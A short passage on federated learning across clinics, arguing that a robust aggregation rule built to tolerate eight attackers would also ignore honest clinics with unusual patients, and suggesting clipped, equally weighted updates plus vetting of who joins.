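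The eight clinics with unusual patients may lose the most. A rule that tolerates eight attackers must be able to ignore any eight clinics that disagree with the rest, and it can't distinguish clinics that lie from clinics that just treat different people. If the clinics started the project to learn from those patients, they might do better to clip the updates, weight them equally, and spend the effort on checking who joins.
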